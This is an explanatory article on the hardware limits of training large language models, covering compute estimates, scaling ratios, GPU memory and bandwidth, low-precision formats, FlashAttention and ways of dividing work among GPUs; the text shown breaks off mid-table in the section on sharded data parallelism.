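# Hardware limits on training large language models: dividing work among GPUs, sparse matrix multiplication and compute forecasts

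## What a training run must compute, store and move

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (additions or multiplications of two numbers) and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The hardware must also move numbers from memory to the circuits that multiply them and from one GPU to another, and this traffic limits how large a run can become.

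Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, according to Jordan in *Training extremely large neural networks across thousands of GPUs*. An example run of 2×10^28 FLOP, to be finished in three months, would be about 500 times larger. That is about twice the 10^28 FLOP at which data movement starts to leave chips idle, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*.

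### From text to matrix multiplication

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, short units from a fixed vocabulary. An English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, typically between several hundred and 16,384. The vectors then pass through a dozen to more than a hundred layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. A feed-forward network then widens the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and narrows it again. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

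A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and nearly all of them are in rectangular matrices. Applying a matrix to a vector means multiplying each weight by one entry of the vector and adding up the products. The model processes many tokens at once, so their vectors form a second matrix and the work becomes matrix multiplication. Other operations add little computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that nonlinear functions and normalisations need a number of operations per token proportional to d, while the weight matrices need a number proportional to d times the width of the feed-forward network. With d around 10^4, the matrices need thousands of times more operations.

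Training repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every position, and the loss, a single number, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The text processed between two updates is a batch, commonly one to ten million tokens. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so updates must run one after another.

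### Six operations per parameter per token

The cost of all this follows from counting what happens to a single weight. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, a pair known as a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. A model with N parameters therefore needs 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs twice as much. If a layer computes Y = XW, where X holds the token vectors and W the weights, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, then the backward pass needs two products. XᵀG gives the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ gives the gradient for the layer before. Each takes as many MACs as the forward multiplication, which adds 4N. Over D tokens the total compute C is

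C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, which remains the standard one. It omits the computation attention performs when it compares tokens with one another, which multiplies vectors by vectors and involves no weights. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model for computer code, puts this at 6SdL FLOP per token for a model with L layers and width d, trained on sequences of S tokens. A transformer of the usual shape has about 12Ld² parameters, so the omitted computation is S/(12d) of the rest. At a width of 16,384, this is 4% for sequences of 8,192 tokens. For million-token sequences it would be more than five times the rest, making the estimate far too low, but developers usually do most of their training on much shorter sequences. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the sub-networks,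 N counts only the parameters that a token uses.

### How much text for how large a model

The rule fixes the product of N and D and leaves the split open. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size: with ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that both should grow equally. One of their three methods was to fit the loss with a formula:

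L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that no model can get below, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. For a fixed product ND, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, the best D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a ratio of 20 corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A when α is 0.35.

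Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. They used the same compute budget as for an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. (6ND gives 5.9×10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla; their figure for Gopher is 5.76×10^23.) Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

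Later work has mostly confirmed that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, but the best number of tokens per parameter varies between studies. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, cite several studies that reproduced the equal growth, including one in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer web datasets, with no trend as compute grew. Other papers disagree about whether the ratio stays constant, partly on the basis of the same measurements. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) concludes from Farseer, a public set of training runs, that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, which means a constant ratio. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted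 a formula in which model size and the amount of training text interact, and found that the best ratio on Farseer fell as compute rose, roughly as C^(−0.14). On their own set of runs, the formula implied a rising ratio.

Those runs were all millions of times smaller than the example run. If an exponent of −0.14 held up to that scale, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall about ninefold. The model would be only about three times larger, because at fixed compute N varies inversely with the square root of the ratio. Commercial developers often depart from the optimum in the other direction, training small models on far more text than the rule suggests because a small model costs less to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Twenty is best treated as a round number from 2022 that gives plausible proportions for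 a large dense model, which uses every parameter for every token.

### From the tensor core to the network

Inside a GPU, circuits called tensor cores multiply small dense blocks of numbers and add the products to a running total. According to NVIDIA, the chip in its current GB300 systems has 640 tensor cores, in 160 groups of four. SRAM, memory on the chip itself, is close to the tensor cores and very fast, but very small. The largest pool of SRAM on an H100, NVIDIA's main training chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 50 megabytes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, holds more than a thousand times as much but delivers data more slowly. Every weight has to move from HBM through SRAM before a tensor core can use it, so the number of operations per byte fetched, called the arithmetic intensity, determines whether arithmetic or memory limits the speed.

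Very fast links called NVLink join a limited number of GPUs into an NVLink domain, which is a server of 8 GPUs for the H100 and a rack of 72 for the GB300. A slower network of InfiniBand or Ethernet cables connects the domains. The table's GB300 figures come from NVIDIA, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large GB300 cluster at NVIDIA. The H100 figures are the standard specifications for its server version, with the usual network card. BF16 and FP8 are number formats that use two bytes and one byte per number, respectively.

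| Per GPU | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense arithmetic, BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s |
| Peak dense arithmetic, FP8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 5,000 TFLOP/s |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| GPUs in an NVLink domain | 8 | 72 |
| NVLink bandwidth, each direction | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Network bandwidth between domains, each direction | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

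(One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.) On a GB300, memory, NVLink and network bandwidth are in the ratio 80 to 9 to 1. Published figures need some care. Jordan lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but that assumes half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern, and the figure for dense matrices is half that. NVIDIA's figure of 1.8 TB/s for the GB300's NVLink is the sum of both directions, which Lockwood's reference notes list as 2×900 GB/s.

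GPUs that share a job exchange data through collectives, communication steps in which a whole group takes part:

- A broadcast copies one GPU's data to all the others, and a scatter deals out a different piece to each.
- A gather collects the pieces on one GPU. An all-gather gives every GPU all the pieces.
- A reduce adds up the data from every GPU and leaves the sum on one of them. A reduce-scatter leaves each GPU with one slice of the sum.
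- An all-reduce gives everyone the whole sum. It amounts to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.
- In an all-to-all, every GPU sends a different piece to every other GPU.

The all-reduce, which adds up gradients from GPUs that have processed different text, matters most for a first estimate. In the common ring method, each of p GPUs passes slices to its neighbour and sends 2(p−1)/p times the size of the data in total, which approaches twice the data size as the group grows. For one gigabyte, this takes about 2 milliseconds over a GB300's NVLink and 20 milliseconds over the network, not counting the delay in starting each message. Those delays add up over the ring's 2(p−1) consecutive rounds. A tree-shaped exchange needs only about 2log₂p rounds, but Avesani and colleagues note that it can congest the links near its root, which makes it better suited to small messages.

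### Sizing the example run

With 20 tokens per parameter, 6ND becomes 120N², which gives the size of the example run. The last line also assumes a realistic speed of 1,060 TFLOP/s per chip, the rate Fan and colleagues measured on 12,288 GB300s. All the results are calculations, and nobody has built such a system.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | √(2×10^28 ÷ 120) | 1.3×10^13 |
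| Tokens | 20 × 1.29×10^13 | 2.6×10^14 |
| Time | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.8×10^6 seconds |
| Speed required | 2×10^28 ÷ 7.78×10^6 | 2.6×10^21 FLOP/s |
| GPUs | 2.57×10^21 ÷ 1.06×10^15 | 2.4 million |

Thirteen trillion parameters is in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' own projection, which pairs 10 trillion parameters with 1.3×10^28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. The training text would fill about a petabyte. SemiAnalysis estimates that a complete installation draws 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, which would bring the total to about 5 gigawatts.

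The GPU count depends heavily on utilisation, the useful arithmetic that a chip achieves as a share of its peak. Work repeated to save memory does not count as useful. The measured rate is 21% of the FP8 peak, which is the relevant peak because Fan and colleagues trained mainly in an 8-bit format. At full utilisation, about 510,000 GPUs would be enough. Their model was a mixture of experts, so a dense model might achieve somewhat higher utilisation on the same chips. The estimate also makes a bolder assumption, that a rate measured on 12,288 GPUs would hold on a system 200 times larger.

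Whether it would, and whether the run is feasible at all, depends on three things. The first is whether the model fits in memory. In BF16 the weights alone take 26 terabytes, more than the 21 terabytes of HBM in a whole 72-GPU rack. Training also stores a gradient for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight and, with the widely used optimiser Adam, two running averages. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, the total is about 207 terabytes, which would fill the HBM of about 720 GPUs, not counting intermediate results. Two million GPUs together have more than enough memory, but each can hold only a small part of the model, so it has to get the rest from other GPUs or send its results to them.

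The chips stay busy if the weights, gradients and intermediate results arrive as fast as the tensor cores can use them. The links that carry this data are slower the further they reach.

Updates to the model must run one after another, so each must be fast enough for the run to finish in time. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens at the end of training Llama 3.1 405B. At that batch size, the example run would need 16 million updates, one every half second, and each GPU would process about seven tokens per update.

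## Keeping a single GPU busy

A GPU that fetched a large weight matrix from HBM to process seven tokens would spend nearly all its time waiting for the weights. Dividing the model differently can give each GPU more tokens and fewer weights. This helps only up to a point, because the tensor cores run at full speed only if each number fetched is used in hundreds of operations.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

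Multiplying an operation's arithmetic intensity, counted here in MACs per byte moved to or from HBM, by the memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate of arithmetic that the memory can support. The roofline model takes whichever limit is lower:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, intensity × memory bandwidth).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a line that rises and then levels off at the chip's peak speed, like the edge of a roof. Operations under the sloped part are memory-bound, and those under the flat part are compute-bound.

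An H100 can do about 10^15 MACs per second on 8-bit numbers, and its HBM delivers 3.35×10^12 bytes per second. The two limits meet at 299 MACs per byte, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes MKN MACs. If the chip reads both inputs once and writes the result once, at one byte per number, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Dividing the bytes by the MACs gives

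bytes per MAC = 1/M + 1/N + 1/K.

Arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time when this sum equals 1/299. For square matrices of side n, the sum is 3/n, so the two balance when n is about 896. When n is half that, the tensor cores can reach only half their peak speed. The balance point is the same in BF16, because the H100 does half as many operations per second and each number takes twice as many bytes.

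Matrices in training are rarely square. A 16,384×16,384 weight matrix must be multiplied by a batch of about 310 tokens to reach balance. With seven tokens, the arithmetic intensity is about 7 MACs per byte, and the chip runs at 2% of its peak.

HBM bandwidth is the first of several limits. Data moves from HBM to a cache shared by the whole chip, then to the SRAM of a streaming multiprocessor (SM), a group of four tensor cores, and then to registers beside the cores. Each step has its own bandwidth and so its own roofline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the time for a multiplication as a fixed start-up time plus the longest of the arithmetic time and the transfer times at each level. They also lower the peak arithmetic rate to match the clock speed that a hot chip can sustain, which is often below the datasheet figure.

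### Whether newer chips are better balanced

Rubin, the successor to the GB300's chip, went into large-scale production in 2026. NVIDIA lists it at 17.5×10^15 FLOP/s for dense 8-bit arithmetic, or 8.75×10^15 MACs per second, with 19.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth. That is 456 MACs per byte, about 1.5 times the H100's ratio at 8 bits, so a square multiplication needs sides of about 1,370 for its arithmetic to take as long as its memory traffic. In BF16, Rubin's peak is only 4×10^15 FLOP/s, so sides of 625 are enough, which is smaller than the H100 needs.

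NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Rubin lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, the company lowered these to 19.2 and 3 TB/s in September without announcing it. At the original 22 TB/s, sides of about 1,190 would have been enough.

The table compares five generations. The V100 and A100 figures for arithmetic, memory and network come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's data on eight-GPU servers, divided by eight. The historical NVLink figures come from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, halved to count only one direction.

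| Per GPU | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 16-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Peak dense FP8 arithmetic, TFLOP/s | none | none | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 1.55 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink, each direction, GB/s | 150 | 300 | 450 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Network, each direction, GB/s | 6 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 225 |
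| Side of a balanced square, 16-bit | 420 | 600 | 890 | 940 | 625 |
| Side of a balanced square, FP8 | none | none | 890 | 940 | 1,370 |

(The H100's 890 uses its exact peak. Rounding that to 10^15 MACs gives 896.)

From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became 32 times faster, HBM 21 times, NVLink 10 times and the network, which started out very slow, 36 times. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is wider in the formats developers now use for training. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became 8.8 times faster, HBM 5.7 times, the network 4.5 times and NVLink only 3.3 times, although an NVLink domain now joins 72 GPUs instead of 8.

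### Why smaller pieces cost more

Dividing a multiplication among GPUs shortens at least one of M, N and K on each GPU, which raises 1/M + 1/N + 1/K. The total traffic grows while the total arithmetic stays the same. The next table shows this for a multiplication with M, N and K all equal to 8,192, in 8-bit numbers on H100s.

| Pieces | Sides of each piece | MACs per byte | Share of peak that memory allows |
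|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 2,731 | 100% |
| 512 | 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 341 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 512 × 512 × 512 | 171 | 57% |
| 512 | 16 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 16 | 5% |

Dividing the problem adds traffic because several GPUs have to read the same numbers. In the undivided problem, the chip reads an input number once and uses it in 8,192 products. With 4,096 pieces, those products are split among 16 GPUs that each have to read the number, so the total traffic is 16 times larger. The last row has as many pieces as the second, but every cut goes through the same side, so each GPU reads an entire weight matrix for 16 tokens. For a fixed amount of work per GPU, traffic is lowest when the three sides of its piece are equal, which is one reason to combine several ways of dividing a model.

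Larger matrices also help keep a GPU busy, but they require wider layers or larger batches, and neither can grow freely. HBM bandwidth matters much less if each GPU's share of the weights is small enough to stay in SRAM between uses, though this takes an enormous number of GPUs.

### The shortest time a multiplication can take

Small multiplications also run into a limit that has nothing to do with bandwidth. A GPU carries out each operation by running a small program called a kernel, and starting and finishing a kernel takes time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications of increasing size on an A100, using cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic. They found three regimes:

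- **Latency-bound.** The smallest multiplications all took about 4.5 microseconds, whatever their size.
- **Occupancy-bound.** Above that, the time grew in proportion to the side of the matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the likely reason is that part of the chip was idle. Each SM computes one tile of the result at a time, and a small result has fewer tiles than the chip has SMs. Longer sides then bring idle SMs into use, and the time grows only because each entry is a longer sum.
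- **Compute-bound.** Once every SM had work, the time grew with the cube of the side, as the number of MACs does.

An A100 running at its 16-bit peak could multiply two square matrices of side 890 in 4.5 microseconds. Other GPUs have similar start-up times, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, so a faster chip needs larger matrices to make that time negligible. In 4.5 microseconds, an H100 could do an 8-bit multiplication of side 1,650, and Rubin could do one of side 3,400. The balanced multiplication of side 896 needs only 0.7 microseconds of arithmetic on an H100, so it would be latency-bound if run as a separate kernel.

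Current training runs are far from this floor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a typical multiplication in training the 2023 model Falcon-180B would take about a millisecond on an A100. Start-up time matters when a run uses so many GPUs that each one's share of a layer takes only microseconds, and it contributes to the latency wall.

### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up the arithmetic and reduces the amount of data to move, but it also limits the range of values. A 4-bit floating-point number can be only 0 or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Current formats work around this by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. MXFP8 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and NVFP4 has one for every 16, plus a scale for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP8 takes 8.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

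On a GB300, tensor cores process MXFP8 at twice the speed of BF16 and NVFP4 at six times the speed of BF16, according to NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The whole run speeds up by less because NVIDIA's recipe keeps about 15% of the network in higher precision. If those layers run in BF16 and the rest run at six times the speed, the multiplications by weights are 3.4 times as fast overall. Attention also stays in higher precision, which further limits the speedup of the whole run.

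Memory and traffic shrink even less. The main copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's averages remain 32-bit numbers, and the sums that GPUs exchange when they share a layer are in BF16. A lower-precision run therefore often has to communicate just as much data in less time. A 4-bit multiplication also writes its result in BF16 or FP32. With a BF16 result, a square NVFP4 multiplication on a GB300 needs sides of about 2,900 for the arithmetic to take as long as the memory traffic, compared with 940 in BF16. Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) note in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* that the software keeps two 8-bit copies of each matrix, because the forward and backward passes need the blocks to run in different directions.

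There is good evidence that 8-bit training preserves model quality. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in MXFP8, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.5% of a BF16 run throughout. They had to round the scale factors up because the published specification, which effectively rounds them down, gave worse results. The run tested only accuracy, because it used Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), which lack MXFP8 arithmetic and had to imitate the format in software.

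Four-bit training needs more precautions. In 2025, NVIDIA reported training a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, and the gap widened to just over 1.5% at the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model, but its coding scores were about three points lower. When every linear layer (the layers that multiply by weight matrices) used 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. NVIDIA therefore kept the most sensitive layers in higher precision. It also spread unusually large values across a block before rounding, and rounded gradients up or down at random so that the errors would cancel on average.

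In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined this recipe with later techniques and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The dense model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. Short trials did not reliably identify the best recipe, because weaker ones often looked better at first and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

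NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) one with 550 billion, of which each token uses 55 billion, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA did not train the larger model entirely in BF16 for comparison. Instead, it took copies at three points, continued training them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and found an average loss gap below 0.4%. This measure is indirect because it captures only the damage that a short period of BF16 training can repair. Training diverged at one stage, and switching to BF16 did not fix it, so rounding was probably not the main cause.

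By the 6ND rule, that run took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, or 1/3,000 of the compute in the example run. Four-bit training clearly works at the size of a large present-day model, but the late failures in smaller runs are a reason for caution about longer ones. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the company that sells the chips.

### Attention without trips to HBM

Attention needs a different remedy because it produces a huge intermediate result. For a sequence of S tokens, each attention head (one of many that run in parallel) multiplies a matrix of queries Q by a matrix of keys K to get an S×S table of scores. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by its row's total. The head uses these weights to average the rows of a third matrix, V.

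With 8,192 tokens and a head width of 128, Q, K, V and the output each take 2 megabytes per head in BF16, while the table of attention scores takes 134. A simple implementation writes the scores to HBM, reads them for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads those back. In total, it moves about 545 megabytes for 1.7×10^10 MACs, or 32 MACs per byte. An H100 needs 148 MACs per byte to run its tensor cores at their BF16 peak, so they could reach about a fifth of that peak.

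FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fuses these steps into one kernel that never writes the table to HBM. The kernel loads a tile of queries into SRAM and goes through the keys and values a tile at a time. To compute the softmax without holding a whole row, it keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row, and rescales its partial output whenever the maximum changes. The result is exact apart from rounding. If K and V stay in the chip's cache while the kernel rereads them, only Q, K, V and the output move to or from HBM, and intensity rises to about 2,000 MACs per byte. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts the actual speedup at two to three times over standard PyTorch code. Fusion also helps with simpler steps such as normalisation, which a kernel can apply to numbers already on the chip.

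Once HBM is no longer the bottleneck, other parts of the chip limit speed. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts clock cycles on a B200, an NVIDIA chip slightly older than the GB300's. For one tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each SM needs 1,024 cycles for the matrix multiplications, 768 for reading its own SRAM and 1,024 for the exponentials in the softmax. The tensor cores do twice as much per cycle as the H100's, but the unit that computes exponentials is no faster. The paper's kernel therefore calculates some exponentials with polynomials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units and skips unnecessary rescaling. It reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the chip's BF16 peak.

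Improvements since then have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that was on average 7.3% faster than that kernel across 24 test cases on a B200, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, the kind language models use. NVIDIA doubled the speed of exponentials in the GB300's chip. *FLAMIA* (2026) provides attention kernels for training in 8 and 4 bits.

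### What a memory-bound kernel looks like in a profile

Engineers use a profiler to find out which limit applies. This tool records how long each kernel runs and how heavily it uses each part of the chip. When a kernel is memory-bound, HBM traffic is close to its maximum and the tensor cores are mostly idle. When it is compute-bound, the reverse is true. If HBM traffic and tensor core use are both low and the kernel lasts only a few microseconds, the likely cause is start-up time or idle SMs. Gaps between kernels mean that the GPU is waiting for instructions or for data from other GPUs.

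In the roofline model, applying the 16,384×16,384 matrix to seven tokens on an H100 requires about 80 microseconds to read 268 megabytes of 8-bit weights and about 2 microseconds for the arithmetic. A profiler should therefore show HBM bandwidth near its limit and the tensor cores about 2% busy, a common pattern when a model generates text. Doubling the number of tokens tests whether memory bandwidth is the limit. If it is, the kernel will still take about 80 microseconds. If the kernel takes twice as long, it is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help.

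## Dividing the model and the data among GPUs

A large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers divide the model, the training data or both among many GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange numbers that a single GPU would have kept in its own memory. The way the work is divided determines how many numbers they exchange and whether they can keep calculating during the exchange.

### What fills the memory

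Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, itemised the usual 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |

At this rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 32 terabytes. Fan and colleagues, who trained a model of that size, report that their GB300s have about 298 GB of HBM each, slightly more than the nominal 288. The model would fill 108 of these GPUs before processing any text. Their model was a mixture of experts, but the GPUs still have to store every expert, including those that a given token skips. Keeping gradients in 32 bits raises the requirement to 18 bytes per parameter. Narayanan uses this figure in the lecture *Efficient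 Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* to calculate that NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B needs 6,120 GB.

Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, need memory too. The backward pass uses each layer's input to compute the gradient for its weights, so the GPU must keep that input until the backward pass returns to the layer. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up everything a standard 16-bit transformer layer stores for a microbatch of T tokens:

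activation memory per layer = Td(34 + 5aS/d) bytes.

Here d is the model's width, a is the number of attention heads and S is the sequence length. The second term comes from the S×S tables of attention scores. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the bracket equals 34 + 80. A single sequence then takes 2.9 GB per layer and 275 GB across all 96 layers, which is nearly all the HBM of a GB300.

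A GPU can avoid most of this memory use by discarding activations and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation keeps only the input of each layer, which reduces GPT-3's 275 GB to 4.8 GB plus the working memory of one layer. The second forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic, since a forward pass takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more time. They proposed repeating only the steps that produce the attention tables, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to compute. For GPT-3, this selective recomputation saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the FLOP. FlashAttention has much the same effect, because it rebuilds the tables tile by tile in the backward pass.

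A real training run also needs memory for communication and some spare memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because the free memory was scattered in blocks that were each too small for the data that had to be stored.

### What each method sends

The table shows roughly how many numbers each GPU sends under the main methods, for a model with N parameters and a microbatch of T tokens. For every method except pipeline parallelism, the exact figure in a group of p GPUs is (p−1)/p times the one shown.

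| Method | What each GPU works on | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, part of the batch | 2N gradients | Once per update |
| Sharded data parallelism | The whole model, a layer at a time, and part of the batch | 3N weights and gradients | Every microbatch |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every weight matrix, all the tokens | 8Td activations per layer | Every microbatch |
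| Context parallelism | Whole layers, part of every sequence | Up to 2Td keys and values per layer in the forward pass | Every microbatch |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers, all the tokens | Td activations forward and Td gradients back | Every microbatch |

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch. All copies start from the same weights. After the backward pass, they average their gradients with an all-reduce, and each copy then makes the same update. With 16-bit gradients, a GPU that holds the whole N-parameter model sends about 4N bytes per update.

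The GPUs can do much of this transfer while they are still computing. The backward pass produces the last layer's gradients first, so the GPUs can start adding those up while they work back through the earlier layers. Even without this overlap, the transfer can add little time. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from one copy of a 530-billion-parameter model to eight, with the same amount of text per copy, the time per step rose from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds.

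A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose each copy of the model is spread over M GPUs and processes t tokens per update. Each GPU then does 6Nt/M FLOP and sends 4N/M bytes. At F FLOP per second and B bytes per second, arithmetic and transfer take equal time when

t = 2F/(3B).

Exchanging gradients takes as long as calculating when each copy of the model processes t tokens, and t does not depend on the model's size. At the 1,060 TFLOP/s that Fan and colleagues measured and a network bandwidth of 100 GB/s, t is about 7,100 tokens. With less text per copy, the GPUs would spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating, even if the two overlapped perfectly. Some network switches can add up the gradients themselves, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say cuts the traffic at each GPU by about half.

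In the example run, a batch of 16 million tokens would be enough for about 2,300 copies of the model at 7,100 tokens each. The run needs 2.4 million GPUs, so more than 1,000 of them would have to share each copy. If engineers overuse data parallelism by adding copies without enlarging the batch, the speed per GPU falls and a profile shows the GPUs waiting for gradients at the end of every step. Enlarging the batch avoids this, but is only useful while larger batches still help the model learn.

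### Sharded data parallelism

Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because every copy stores the same weights, gradients and optimiser averages. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, divides them among the copies in three stages. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 64 GPUs, they calculated the memory per GPU:

| What the GPUs divide | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB |
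| Optimiser data, including the 32-bit weights | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser data, gradients and 16-bit weights | 1.9 GB |

Dividing the optimiser data and gradients adds no traffic, because an all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, and the optimiser can run between the two. Each GPU receives the summed gradients for its own slice of the model in the reduce-scatter, updates that slice, and sends the new weights to the other GPUs in the all-gather.

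Dividing the 16-bit weights as well increases the traffic between GPUs by a factor of 1.5. Each GPU has to fetch a layer before using it, then discards it to save memory and has to fetch it again for the backward pass. The two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter transfer 3N numbers instead of 2N. If the batch consists of several microbatches, the GPUs repeat the whole exchange for each one.

A GPU can request the next layer's weights while it is still calculating the current layer because, as Fan and colleagues point out, fetching weights does not depend on the previous layer's results. This hides the transfer completely if each GPU has enough tokens per microbatch. With 16-bit weights, the GPU sends 6N bytes per microbatch and does 6N FLOP per token, so the threshold is F/B tokens. On GB300s this is about 1,200 tokens over NVLink and 10,600 over the network. Sending weights in 8 bits lowers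 the threshold. In practice the thresholds are somewhat higher, because a GPU calculates faster than its average speed while it is multiplying.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, showed what happens below the threshold. They trained a GPT-3-sized model with full sharding and no other way of dividing it, and kept the batch at 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

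| A100 GPUs | Tokens per GPU | TFLOP/s per GPU | Days for 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 8,192 | 144 | 90 |
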